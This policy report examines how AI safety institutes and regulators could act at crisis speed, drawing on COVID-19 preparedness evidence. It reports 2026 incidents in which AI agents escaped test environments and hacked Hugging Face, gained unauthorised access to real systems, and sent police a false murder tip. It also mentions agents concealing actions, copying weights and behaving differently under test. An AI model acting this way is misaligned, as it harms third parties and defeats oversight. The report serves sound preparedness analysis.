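# Preparing AI safety institutes and regulators to act at crisis speed

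## Crisis speed and the AI bodies that would need it

Crisis speed is the ability of a public body to go from first warning to effective action before most of the avoidable harm has happened. Fire services organise their work around it, but most regulators do not, because the problems they deal with usually develop over months or years. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some public bodies acted within days and others lost weeks, often because of whether they already had the necessary powers, contracts, staff, money and habits in place. Governments have since created bodies to test and regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI), most of them since late 2023. The question now is who could act, and how soon, if an AI system began causing serious harm tonight.

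Events in 2026 have made the question less remote. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported several incidents in which AI agents from the developers OpenAI and Anthropic left their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites. (An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs or sending messages.)

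### The five steps of a response

A body can be quick at one part of an emergency and stuck at the next, so it helps to split a response into five steps:

1. Detect: someone notices the harm, or signs of it, and word reaches a public body.
2. Verify: technical staff establish whether the report is true, which model is involved and how serious the danger is.
3. Decide: an official with the authority to do so chooses a measure.
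4. Carry out: the developer, or another company that runs the model, puts the measure into effect, and someone checks that it worked.
5. Review: the body continues, eases or ends the measure, and later works out what to change before the next emergency.

Suppose an agent built on a widely used model starts breaking into hospital networks at eleven at night. The hospitals see only failing computers, and their security contractors may not suspect an AI agent until morning. The developer's logs would show which account is responsible, but a public body can read them only if it has an arrangement with the developer or a legal right to demand them. Its lawyers may then spend a day working out whether anyone can legally order a suspension. Carrying out the order might take minutes. The response time includes all of these steps, so the power to suspend a model within an hour helps little if the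 body needs four days to find out what happened.

The closest official counterpart to this chain is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It contains ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Under these practices, the company itself collects the evidence and shuts down the agent. Notifying the government is the ninth practice, but it need not happen late, because the agencies want companies to consult the practices throughout an incident. All ten are voluntary, so a public body that relies on them starts its own chain only when the company chooses to notify it.

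The guidance also doesn't cover every emergency a government might face. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. If a criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital, the attack falls outside this definition because someone instructed it. The agencies do include near-misses, meaning events that could foreseeably have become control incidents. Near-misses matter for detection because they can give a warning before anyone is harmed.

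Most existing law in this area concerns detection. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, counts three jurisdictions that require developers to report AI incidents (California, New York and the European Union), but adds that "reporting is not response". It also says that no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Participants at a federal workshop in May 2026 made a similar distinction. NIST's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), treat continuously sharing safety knowledge, formally notifying a government body and responding to an incident as three separate activities.

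### Five preparations

Standby capacity is the general name for powers, contracts, people, money and procedures that a body keeps ready but mostly does not use between crises. Five kinds are relevant here:

- Legal authority is a power, already in law when the crisis starts, to demand information or to issue binding instructions such as a halt order, which tells a company to slow, restrict, suspend or withdraw an AI model or service.
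- An access agreement settles in advance the terms on which a developer gives a public body its models, records and staff.
- Reserve staff are vetted specialists who work elsewhere and whom the body can call in at short notice.
- Emergency money, or a contingency fund, is money that a government approves in advance and that officials can spend once stated conditions hold.
- Rehearsed procedures are written steps that officials have practised, for instance in a tabletop exercise, where they talk through their decisions in an invented crisis.

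Access agreements and reserve staff mainly speed up verification, while legal authority speeds up the decision. Money helps wherever the body must buy something quickly, such as computing time for tests. Rehearsal is the only one of the five that mainly reduces delays between steps, such as when a finding sits in an inbox because nobody knows who should receive it.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave an early statement of the general idea in *AI Emergency Preparedness*. They defined emergency preparedness as a government's ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats from AI. They drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts also prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come. They worked through three hypothetical scenarios: a system that escapes human control after speeding up AI research, a foreign actor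 that steals a powerful model, and users who bypass a publicly released model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they asked how the US federal government would notice the threat, what it could do and where it would fail. In the loss-of-control scenario, some of the developer's employees are already worried but do not know whom in government to contact, so the government fails to detect the threat even though the information exists.

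Wasil and colleagues make ten recommendations, including an emergency preparedness unit, a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside companies, regular drills, and agreed triggers, which are findings or events that allow or require a body to use an emergency power. The evidence for these recommendations is limited because the scenarios were chosen for plausibility, with no estimate of their likelihood. The exercise can therefore reveal gaps in preparation, such as a missing telephone number, but not how much a government should spend on the problem.

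*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), published a year later by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, reached overlapping conclusions. It asks the federal government to build its capacity for situational awareness, agile policymaking and incident response, and recommends tabletop exercises with companies, contingency plans that allow faster policy action, and a standing process for reviewing incidents afterward. It also asks officials to plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary measures prove inadequate. Neither set of recommendations includes a contingency fund or a reserve of outside specialists, although both are common in other kinds of emergency planning.

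### Institutes and regulators

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and advises on their risks, usually without power to compel anyone. A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, give orders and impose penalties. The two are fast at different steps of a crisis response. An institute that has already tested a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) may be able to verify a warning in hours, but it must then persuade someone else to act. A regulator can order action but may lack the staff to judge whether it should. The bodies that exist in late 2026 fall roughly into these two groups, but their names don't reliably indicate their powers.

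The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It tests frontier models before and after release. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its US counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Parliament has given it no statutory powers, so it cannot compel developers to do anything and relies on their agreement for access. A binding order in Britain would have to come from ministers or from a regulator whose main task is something else, such as online safety or data protection.

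The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch, which probably led to the latest name change. In federal documents, "SI" therefore means AI in general, though elsewhere it means AI far beyond human ability.

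CAISSI sits within NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and cannot compel anyone either. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its official remit as serving as industry's main contact point in government, helping to develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. The agreements let it see some models early. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after deployment. A different Commerce Department bureau administers export controls, which are binding. CAISSI is short of money and has no permanent director, and its staff now report informally to the White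 House, as ABC News found.

The EU AI Office can compel developers, but only through the European Commission, the EU's executive, of which it is part. The office supervises the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those rules by demanding documents, evaluating models, requiring providers to restrict or withdraw them from the European market, and imposing fines. The office does the technical work and prepares the case. The people who verify and the people who decide are thus closer together than in London or Washington, but an urgent order still has to pass from the office's specialists to the Commission.

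California has given the work to existing agencies. A state law in force since January 2026, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law lets the state compel disclosure but not shut a model down. The reporting duty also has a gap, and in September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on extending it to loss-of-control incidents such as the recent hackings, as Kuang reported. The Government Operations Agency responded in November after consulting the emergency office and four outside experts. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations, which include verified shutdown protocols inside companies and state authority to order an immediate shutdown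 in an emergency. These are proposals to change the law, but the governor's headline describes the shutdown authority as "new", which is easy to misread as meaning that the state already has it.

New York's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act, a 2025 state law on frontier AI. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that large developers will have to register with the office, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration opened in November. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens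 AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A separate team under the attorney general will enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. New York will be able to compel registration and reporting only from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul has said the state could look into an emergency "kill switch".

China has both kinds of body. The Cyberspace Administration of China is a regulator with wide powers over online services. Under generative AI rules that took effect in 2023, providers of services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. The authorities can order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, but not models that a company develops and uses only internally. The China AI Safety and Development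 Association, a network of research institutions that began work in 2025, represents the country in exchanges with foreign safety institutes but cannot compel anyone. China's national emergency plan, which grades events by severity, lists AI security among its risks.

Today, the Commission and the Chinese authorities could give a binding order under laws written for AI. The British and American institutes could do much of the testing but would have to hand their findings to another body. Companies' responsibilities are also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on the May workshop, which had more than 400 participants, lists as future work clarifying the responsibilities of a model's developers, those who deploy it in products, and its users.

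### Models that a developer can switch off, and models that nobody can

The effect of an order depends on where the model runs. Most of the best-known systems are hosted, meaning that the model stays on computers the developer owns or rents and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can block one account, disable one function or stop the service for everybody, and can do so quickly if it has kept the means ready. In the summer of 2026, two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed a bill that, according to Spangler, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or fully shut down a system. Even a complete shutdown will not stop malicious software that an agent has already planted in, say, a hospital's network.

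The parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, are public. Anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run a copy, and nobody can recall the copies. According to NIST, the US centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April, and has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026. Officials can use such assessments to warn users and help defenders. If one revealed a grave danger, they could ask download sites to remove the files, order cloud companies to stop running the model and tell likely targets how to protect themselves. These measures would reduce the harm, but they would not stop a determined user with a private copy.

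A developer can also lose the ability to shut down a hosted model if someone else obtains its weights. Wasil and colleagues warned in 2024 that a leak or theft of a powerful model's weights could significantly undermine a government's ability to respond, so they included protecting weights in emergency preparedness. A newer concern is that an agent could copy model weights, and NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to pay particular attention to channels that would allow this. For a hosted model, a public body has time to act from the first warning until the developer loses control of the only copies. For an open-weight model, a halt order could be fully effective only before publication, when there may have been no warning at all.

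## What COVID-19 shows about preparation and speed

The case for all five preparations assumes that bodies that prepare will act sooner in a crisis. COVID-19 allows a rough test, because almost every government faced the same virus within a few months, and outside assessors had scored most of them on preparedness shortly before. The evidence only partly supports the assumption, and some of it suggests the opposite.

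### Preparedness scores and the first comparisons

The best-known score is the Global Health Security Index. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit and published it in October 2019. It rates 195 countries from 0 to 100 on prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which covers governance and social conditions. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a separate assessment, the Joint External Evaluation, for countries that volunteer.

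*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. It used modelled estimates of infections per head and of the share of infected people who died, both adjusted for conditions mostly outside a government's short-term control, such as age, income and altitude. Neither the index nor the WHO evaluation had a meaningful link to either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic scored low but kept both rates low.

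Trust was a better predictor. Countries where people trusted their government, and especially each other, had fewer infections. The study cannot show that this link is causal. If it is, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have prevented about 40% of infections worldwide, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%. The study left about 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained.

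Infections and deaths are also indirect measures of speed, since a government can act within days and lose control a year later. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, measured the speed of detection more directly. For the 26 countries that had reported a case by 20 February 2020, they counted the days from 31 December 2019, when WHO's China office learned of the outbreak, to the first confirmed case. The median was 26 days for the best-prepared group, 30 for the middle group and 27 for the two least-prepared countries. Excluding Nepal, an outlier, a country's risk of receiving infected air passengers from China explained about 63% of the variation, and preparedness scores explained very little more.

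This test has a serious weakness because nobody knows when the virus reached each country. A country that found its first case after 40 days may have been slow to detect the virus or may have had no earlier cases to find. The comparison of delays also leaves out countries that had cases but missed them all, although these are the most important countries to include in a test of detection.

### Correcting for age and uncounted deaths

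Some early studies found more deaths in countries that scored higher on preparedness. This is partly because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, have older populations, whom the virus kills more often, and count their cases and deaths more completely. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) concluded that the pattern was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks.

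*Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many infections countries missed. High-income countries recorded about 28% of their infections up to the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa less than 0.5%. After correcting for undercounting and income, the study found that a 10% higher index score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days after a country's first case, and 9.1% fewer over 300 days. A larger early effect would fit with preparation helping countries act faster, but the margins of error overlap too much to establish that the two effects differ.

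A smaller comparison of major EU countries and the United Kingdom, in Goldschmidt's *The Global Health Security Index* (2022), suggests the opposite order. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher index scores tended to have more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed to −0.55 by July 2021. In these countries, whatever the index measures seems to have helped more with the long crisis than with the first weeks.

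The fullest correction for age comes from Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. For 183 countries they calculated a comparative mortality ratio:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ the sum, over all age groups, of (US COVID-19 death rate × the country's population in that group)

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected in normal years. The age-corrected ratio compares a country's excess deaths with the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate, so a ratio of 2 means twice as many. Before the age correction, the preparedness index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths (0.11). After the correction, the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths given the ages of their populations. With income held constant, each additional five points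 on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

The result appears with death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research institute, but not with those from WHO or *The Economist*. In countries that score below 40 on the index, the institute's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's, and few of those countries have death records reliable enough to show which are closer. Three of the eight authors also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index. Bollyky and colleagues used the same institute's models in the conflicting 2022 study, so the choice of data does not explain why the results differ. The two teams measured different outcomes and adjusted for different factors.

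In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson summarise their December 2025 analysis, which separates 47 islands from 142 other jurisdictions. Earlier work had pooled the two groups. Outside the islands, a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people could expect about 27 fewer if its score on the index were ten points higher, after controls for income and corruption. Among islands the score made no difference. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, against 193 elsewhere, probably because they could close their borders.

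*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. Countries with higher scores on the index had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but in most years the link was no longer statistically significant once advanced and emerging economies were separated. The index may therefore partly measure wealth and stable institutions, although splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a real effect harder to detect. In 2021, higher scores for early detection and risk environment were still associated with lower mortality.

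Together, the corrected studies make it unlikely that preparedness did harm, and they suggest a modest benefit. They provide little evidence on whether prepared governments acted sooner.

### Which European governments closed first

In *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021) recorded when the governments of up to 31 European countries announced school closures and national lockdowns before April 2020, and how many confirmed cases each country had at the time. A government that acted at a low case count was fast relative to its outbreak.

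More capable governments were slower to act. A country one standard deviation higher on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness had nearly three times as many cases when it closed its schools. Countries with higher Global Health Security Index scores also acted later, as did those that routinely consult outside experts early in policymaking. Countries that had recently updated their pandemic plans did not act faster. Decentralised states tended to be slow, while countries with a separate health ministry were faster.

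More effective governments still acted later when Toshkov and colleagues controlled for the date of the first case, so the delay is not fully explained by the virus reaching the well-governed countries of western Europe first, when governments had less warning. They suggest that weaker governments acted early and hard because they knew their hospitals could not cope, while stronger ones trusted their ability to handle the consequences later. When they added national income and hospital capacity to the model, the link between effectiveness and delay shrank but did not disappear, so fear of full hospitals explains at most part of it. They also say that some eastern European governments grew overconfident after their success in spring and imposed restrictions too late in the autumn.

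Differences in testing may skew the result, because countries that test more find more cases, which can make a capable government look slower than it was. However, a second model that counted days since the first case gave mostly similar results. The sample is small, and the study presents its results as associations. An early lockdown is also not always the best response. Governing parties with more authoritarian values acted faster, so speed can reflect a willingness to restrict people as well as good preparation.

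The evidence on trust is also mixed. High-trust countries in this sample acted later, perhaps because their governments expected people to follow advice without orders. *Why political trust and voluntary compliance have been key* (Besley and Dann, 2023) argues that trust supported European governments' responsiveness. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2020), a review of early research, notes that in theory trust should make restrictions easier to enact. Trust could have both effects, making people more willing to comply with a measure while giving governments less reason to rush it.

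The comparison offers almost no direct evidence on emergency law, because none of its variables records which powers a government already held. One indirect clue is that coalition governments, minority governments and countries with two legislative chambers were no slower than others. Toshkov and colleagues think this may be because most governments passed emergency measures that strengthened the executive. If a parliament can create a power within days, holding that power beforehand saves only those days. Plümper and Neumayer, in *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, note that political science theories, including those about checks on government, have explained very little of Europe's early response.

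### Why a general score can miss a useful preparation

A response time is the sum of the delays at each step, but an index averages many capacities. A country can have excellent laboratories, a large stockpile and a trained workforce, and still lose three weeks because a rule stops the laboratories from using their own test. That rule will barely lower its index score. The United States ranked first on the index but only 41st of 57 high-income countries on the comparative mortality ratio. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) attribute its poor response partly to early rules that prevented the rapid use of diagnostic equipment, along with conflicting state policies and mixed public messages.

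The index is also an inventory of plans and resources, so it cannot show whether leaders will use them or whether a plan will fit the emergency that occurs. The Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford compared the United Kingdom, Italy, Germany, Australia and Singapore over the first half of 2020 and found that British planners had not checked whether their influenza plan could be adapted to a different disease. The school concluded that specific crisis plans mattered less than the overall condition of the state, including how well central and local government already worked together. This suggests that adding a single preparation to a weak institution may achieve little. However, its ten factors that support success include a clear legal framework for emergencies and knowing in advance who does what.

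The 2023 analysis gives separate results for some preparations. With income held constant, a five-point higher score for emergency planning was associated with a mortality ratio 0.07 lower, and the 95% confidence interval only just excluded zero. The estimate for exercising response plans was larger (0.11 lower), but its interval ran from 0.29 lower to 0.06 higher. The intervals for financing (0.07 lower) and for deploying medical supplies and staff (0.02 lower) also included zero. Such data cannot distinguish useful preparations from useless ones, so most of the evidence that specific preparations save time comes from individual cases that show the delay a preparation removed.

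### The selection problem

The familiar cases include South Korea's quick approval of tests, clinical trials that researchers had prepared in advance, and retired health workers who returned to service. People remember these cases because they succeeded, so they are a biased sample, which can make something look like a cause of success when it isn't.

Suppose that 20 countries have an emergency approval power, 20 do not, and four in each group respond quickly. The power makes no difference to speed. But an author who visits only the four quick countries that have it will meet officials who sincerely credit it for their quick response. To learn that it made no difference, the author would also have to visit the 16 slow countries that had the power and the four quick countries that did not.

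South Korea shows how hard it is to isolate one cause of a fast response. *Legal Provision for Crisis Preparedness* (Lewis, 2020) describes how the country set up a round-the-clock emergency operations centre with rapid response teams after an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS in 2015. South Korea therefore entered 2020 with new institutions and a recent memory of a similar disease, and either could have made officials quicker. It also matters when an author picks cases. In May 2020, several eastern European governments would have been good examples of a fast response, but by December they would not.

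Case studies remain useful when they record the date of each step. If one agency approved a product in a week under an existing procedure, and a comparable agency spent six weeks drafting a procedure first, having one ready is a plausible cause of the difference. The record cannot show how often the same procedure fails elsewhere.

### From pandemics to AI incidents

Even a preparation that saved weeks in 2020 might do little for an AI safety institute or regulator. Pandemics are rare. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and Lewis points out that budgets for preparation get cut between such events. AI incidents of some kind already happen several times a year, including the 2026 cases in which agents left their test environments. AI bodies therefore have more chances than pandemic planners to time their responses to minor incidents and fix what was slow. But none of those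 incidents has caused harm on the scale of a pandemic, so success with small ones could produce the same false confidence that may have delayed Europe's stronger governments.

AI incidents also differ from pandemics in who holds the evidence. Hospitals and laboratories in every country can examine patients and identify a pandemic virus themselves, but the developer usually holds the decisive records of an AI incident. Access agreements therefore matter more than one would infer from the COVID-19 data.

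An AI incident may be much easier to stop at its source than a pandemic. A developer can suspend a hosted model on its own, whereas governments could not switch off the virus and needed millions of people to comply with lockdowns. Public trust should therefore matter less for a halt order than it did for a lockdown, though it would still matter for warnings that ask hospitals or businesses to disconnect systems. An open-weight model is more like the virus, because its developer cannot suspend copies that others have downloaded.

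A virus evolves, but it cannot plan around government measures as a criminal using an AI model can. The criminal can switch to another provider, attack at a weekend, or stay just below a published threshold for government action. An AI agent might also conceal what it has done. Officials therefore cannot assume that a measure that worked last time will work again, and publishing every detail of a response plan may help the attacker.

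False alarms will probably be more common with AI than with pandemics. A laboratory can confirm a new virus, even if nobody yet knows how far it will spread, whereas a suspicious computer log might come from a dangerous agent, an ordinary hacker or a software fault. When real emergencies are rare, most alarms will be false even if the checks are good. Suppose a body receives 1,000 alarming reports a year, of which two are real emergencies, and its checks catch both but wrongly confirm 2% of the rest. It will declare about 22 emergencies, and 20 of them will be false. But suspending one model for a day does far less harm than closing a country's schools, so a regulator can tolerate more mistakes if its first measures are narrow and easy to reverse.

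None of the five preparations has strong cross-country evidence behind it, and each carries over to AI only under certain conditions.

| Preparation | Strength of the COVID-19 evidence | What must hold for it to carry over to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Weak. Toshkov and colleagues did not measure existing powers. The Blavatnik School of Government lists a clear legal framework as a success factor, and individual cases such as South Korea's test approvals add some support. | The order reaches a company that can still stop the model, and officials can issue it faster than a legislature could pass a new law. |
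| Access agreements | Indirect. Jang and colleagues link early detection to lower mortality, and prepared clinical trials offer a partial parallel. | The developer's records reveal the problem, and the developer hands them over promptly and in full. |
| Reserve staff | Weak. The estimate for deploying medical supplies and staff is close to zero, so the support comes from cases such as returning health workers. | Enough specialists work outside the affected company, and their employers release them during the crisis. |
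| Emergency money | Weak. The estimate for financing points towards fewer deaths but is too imprecise to rule out no effect. | Lack of money is what causes the delay, and the computing time or expertise is available to buy. |
| Rehearsed procedures | Weak to moderate. Emergency planning has a small link to lower mortality, but the estimate for exercises is imprecise. | Officials fix the faults that a rehearsal exposes, and the procedures can adapt to an opponent who changes tactics. |

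## Deciding how fast the body must be

The COVID-19 data do not show which preparation saves the most time, so an AI body has to work this out from its own procedures. It can start by setting a target response time and comparing it with how long each response step takes now.

### Building a time budget

A time budget divides the target among the steps that come before a measure takes effect:

response time = detection + verification + decision + carrying out

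Suppose, for illustration, that a body expects to take 6 hours to detect an incident, 72 to verify it, 4 to decide on a measure and 2 to carry it out, for a total of 84 hours. Halving the verification time would save 36 hours, while halving the decision time would save only 2. This body would therefore gain far more from reading the developer's logs on the first night, which would speed up verification, than from a law that lets one official sign an order alone. Review comes after the measure is carried out and needs its own deadline.

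Whether 84 hours is fast enough depends on how quickly the harm builds up. The target for crisis speed should be no later than when half of the avoidable harm has happened. If an attack does damage at a steady rate over four days, that point comes after 48 hours. A response after 84 hours prevents only an eighth of the damage, and halving the decision time raises this to about 15%. Halving verification cuts the total to 48 hours and prevents half of the damage. If the same damage were spread over a month, the original 84 hours would already prevent almost nine-tenths of it. A body therefore needs a separate target for each kind of emergency it expects to handle.

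The estimates should assume bad conditions. A decision can be made in four hours only if the responsible official can be reached. If that official works only office hours, a finding that arrives at 6 p.m. on Friday waits 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is almost as long as the verification step. Exercises can reveal such delays and provide measured times to replace guesses.

A body can also act before it has finished verifying a report. It might spend 8 hours establishing that the report is probably true and serious, suspend one function of the model, and use the other 64 hours to decide whether to continue the suspension. The first measure would then take effect after 20 hours. Acting this early leads to more false alarms, so the first measure should be narrow.

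### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into part of its systems. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives most of the dates:

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
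- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue.
- 5 to 7 July: another alert led staff to a serious compromise of an internal service. They took the service offline, made changes, and resumed testing on 7 July.
- 8 to 13 July: agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face, doing most of the damage from 11 July.
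- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
- 19 and 20 July: a new alert led OpenAI to connect its own agents to the breach, and staff began to contain them.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

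Counting from 8 July, detection was the slowest step. OpenAI took 11 days to notice something wrong, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six. Linking the agents to the breach took about one more day, and the first containment measures followed within hours. Stopping the main model completely took another five days, so the two hours in the invented budget look optimistic, at least for a model that a company uses in many internal projects.

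Starting the clock on 27 June changes the diagnosis, because the 22-day delay before the alert of 19 July was partly a failure to escalate. The monitoring tool had worked, and staff had correctly identified the source of the activity, but they let the test run. Nobody passed the finding to a person who recognised the danger and could stop the test. OpenAI adds that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication with each other was. The company has accepted that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Better monitoring alone might have produced more alerts for staff to set aside.

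An 84-hour response would have been too slow even if it had begun when an agent got past OpenAI's network controls late on 9 July. It would have ended around midday on 13 July, the last day of the attack. A 48-hour response would have ended late on 11 July, when agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's credentials but had not finished expanding their access.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before the developer did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, reports that it detected the intrusion earlier that week. The company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which it estimates took hours instead of the usual days. The hosted models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own computers. An AI safety institute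 could hit the same obstacle during verification. It can avoid this with little effort if, before an emergency, it chooses and tests a model it can run itself.

Even with that analysis, Hugging Face could not tell which company's model had attacked it. It learned the answer on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had collected and asked about them. Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Once the two companies compared records, they quickly verified the source. A public body that received reports from both could have done the same, but not much earlier, because OpenAI did not realise before 19 July that it had anything to report.

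Public bodies had little part in the response. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, could not establish when the federal government learned of it. According to Sabin, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the last week of August, five weeks after the company accepted responsibility. Lieu and Moran reacted sooner in Congress, citing the breach when they introduced their shutdown bill on 23 July, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports.

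Outside review took longer still. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They published 91 pages on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Six weeks is reasonable for a review, but a regulator deciding whether other tests should continue would have needed provisional findings much sooner.

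### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip through the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

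*Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, which was 81 days after the tip was sent and less than three weeks after Anthropic discovered it. The police had the tip in their records from the start, but they did not know that an AI model had written it until Anthropic told them.

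A faster response would have prevented almost no harm here. Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". A regulator would have little reason to keep staff on call overnight for stray web forms. But the same delay would matter if a model had sent a convincing false warning to a hospital or an emergency service, and the developer would have had no obvious reason to find that message sooner.

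Other incidents at Anthropic went unnoticed for longer. On 30 July the company disclosed three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, which the company missed in that search because it had overlooked a set of records. It found those records in August while preparing material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. A deliberate search can evidently find old incidents within weeks, so much of the delay came before anyone looked.

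Outsiders had trouble establishing even that much. On 10 August, Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, and Anthropic did not answer. In a follow-up letter, his office asked again, along with who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A body with no right to the records can spend weeks of its verification time waiting for a reply.

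### What detection and escalation require

RAND, an American policy research organisation, had identified both weaknesses in July 2025, a year before the Hugging Face breach. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. The researchers found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to such an emergency or which warning signs matter most. Detection depended mainly on developers testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards, and independent evaluators checked little of this work. A model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

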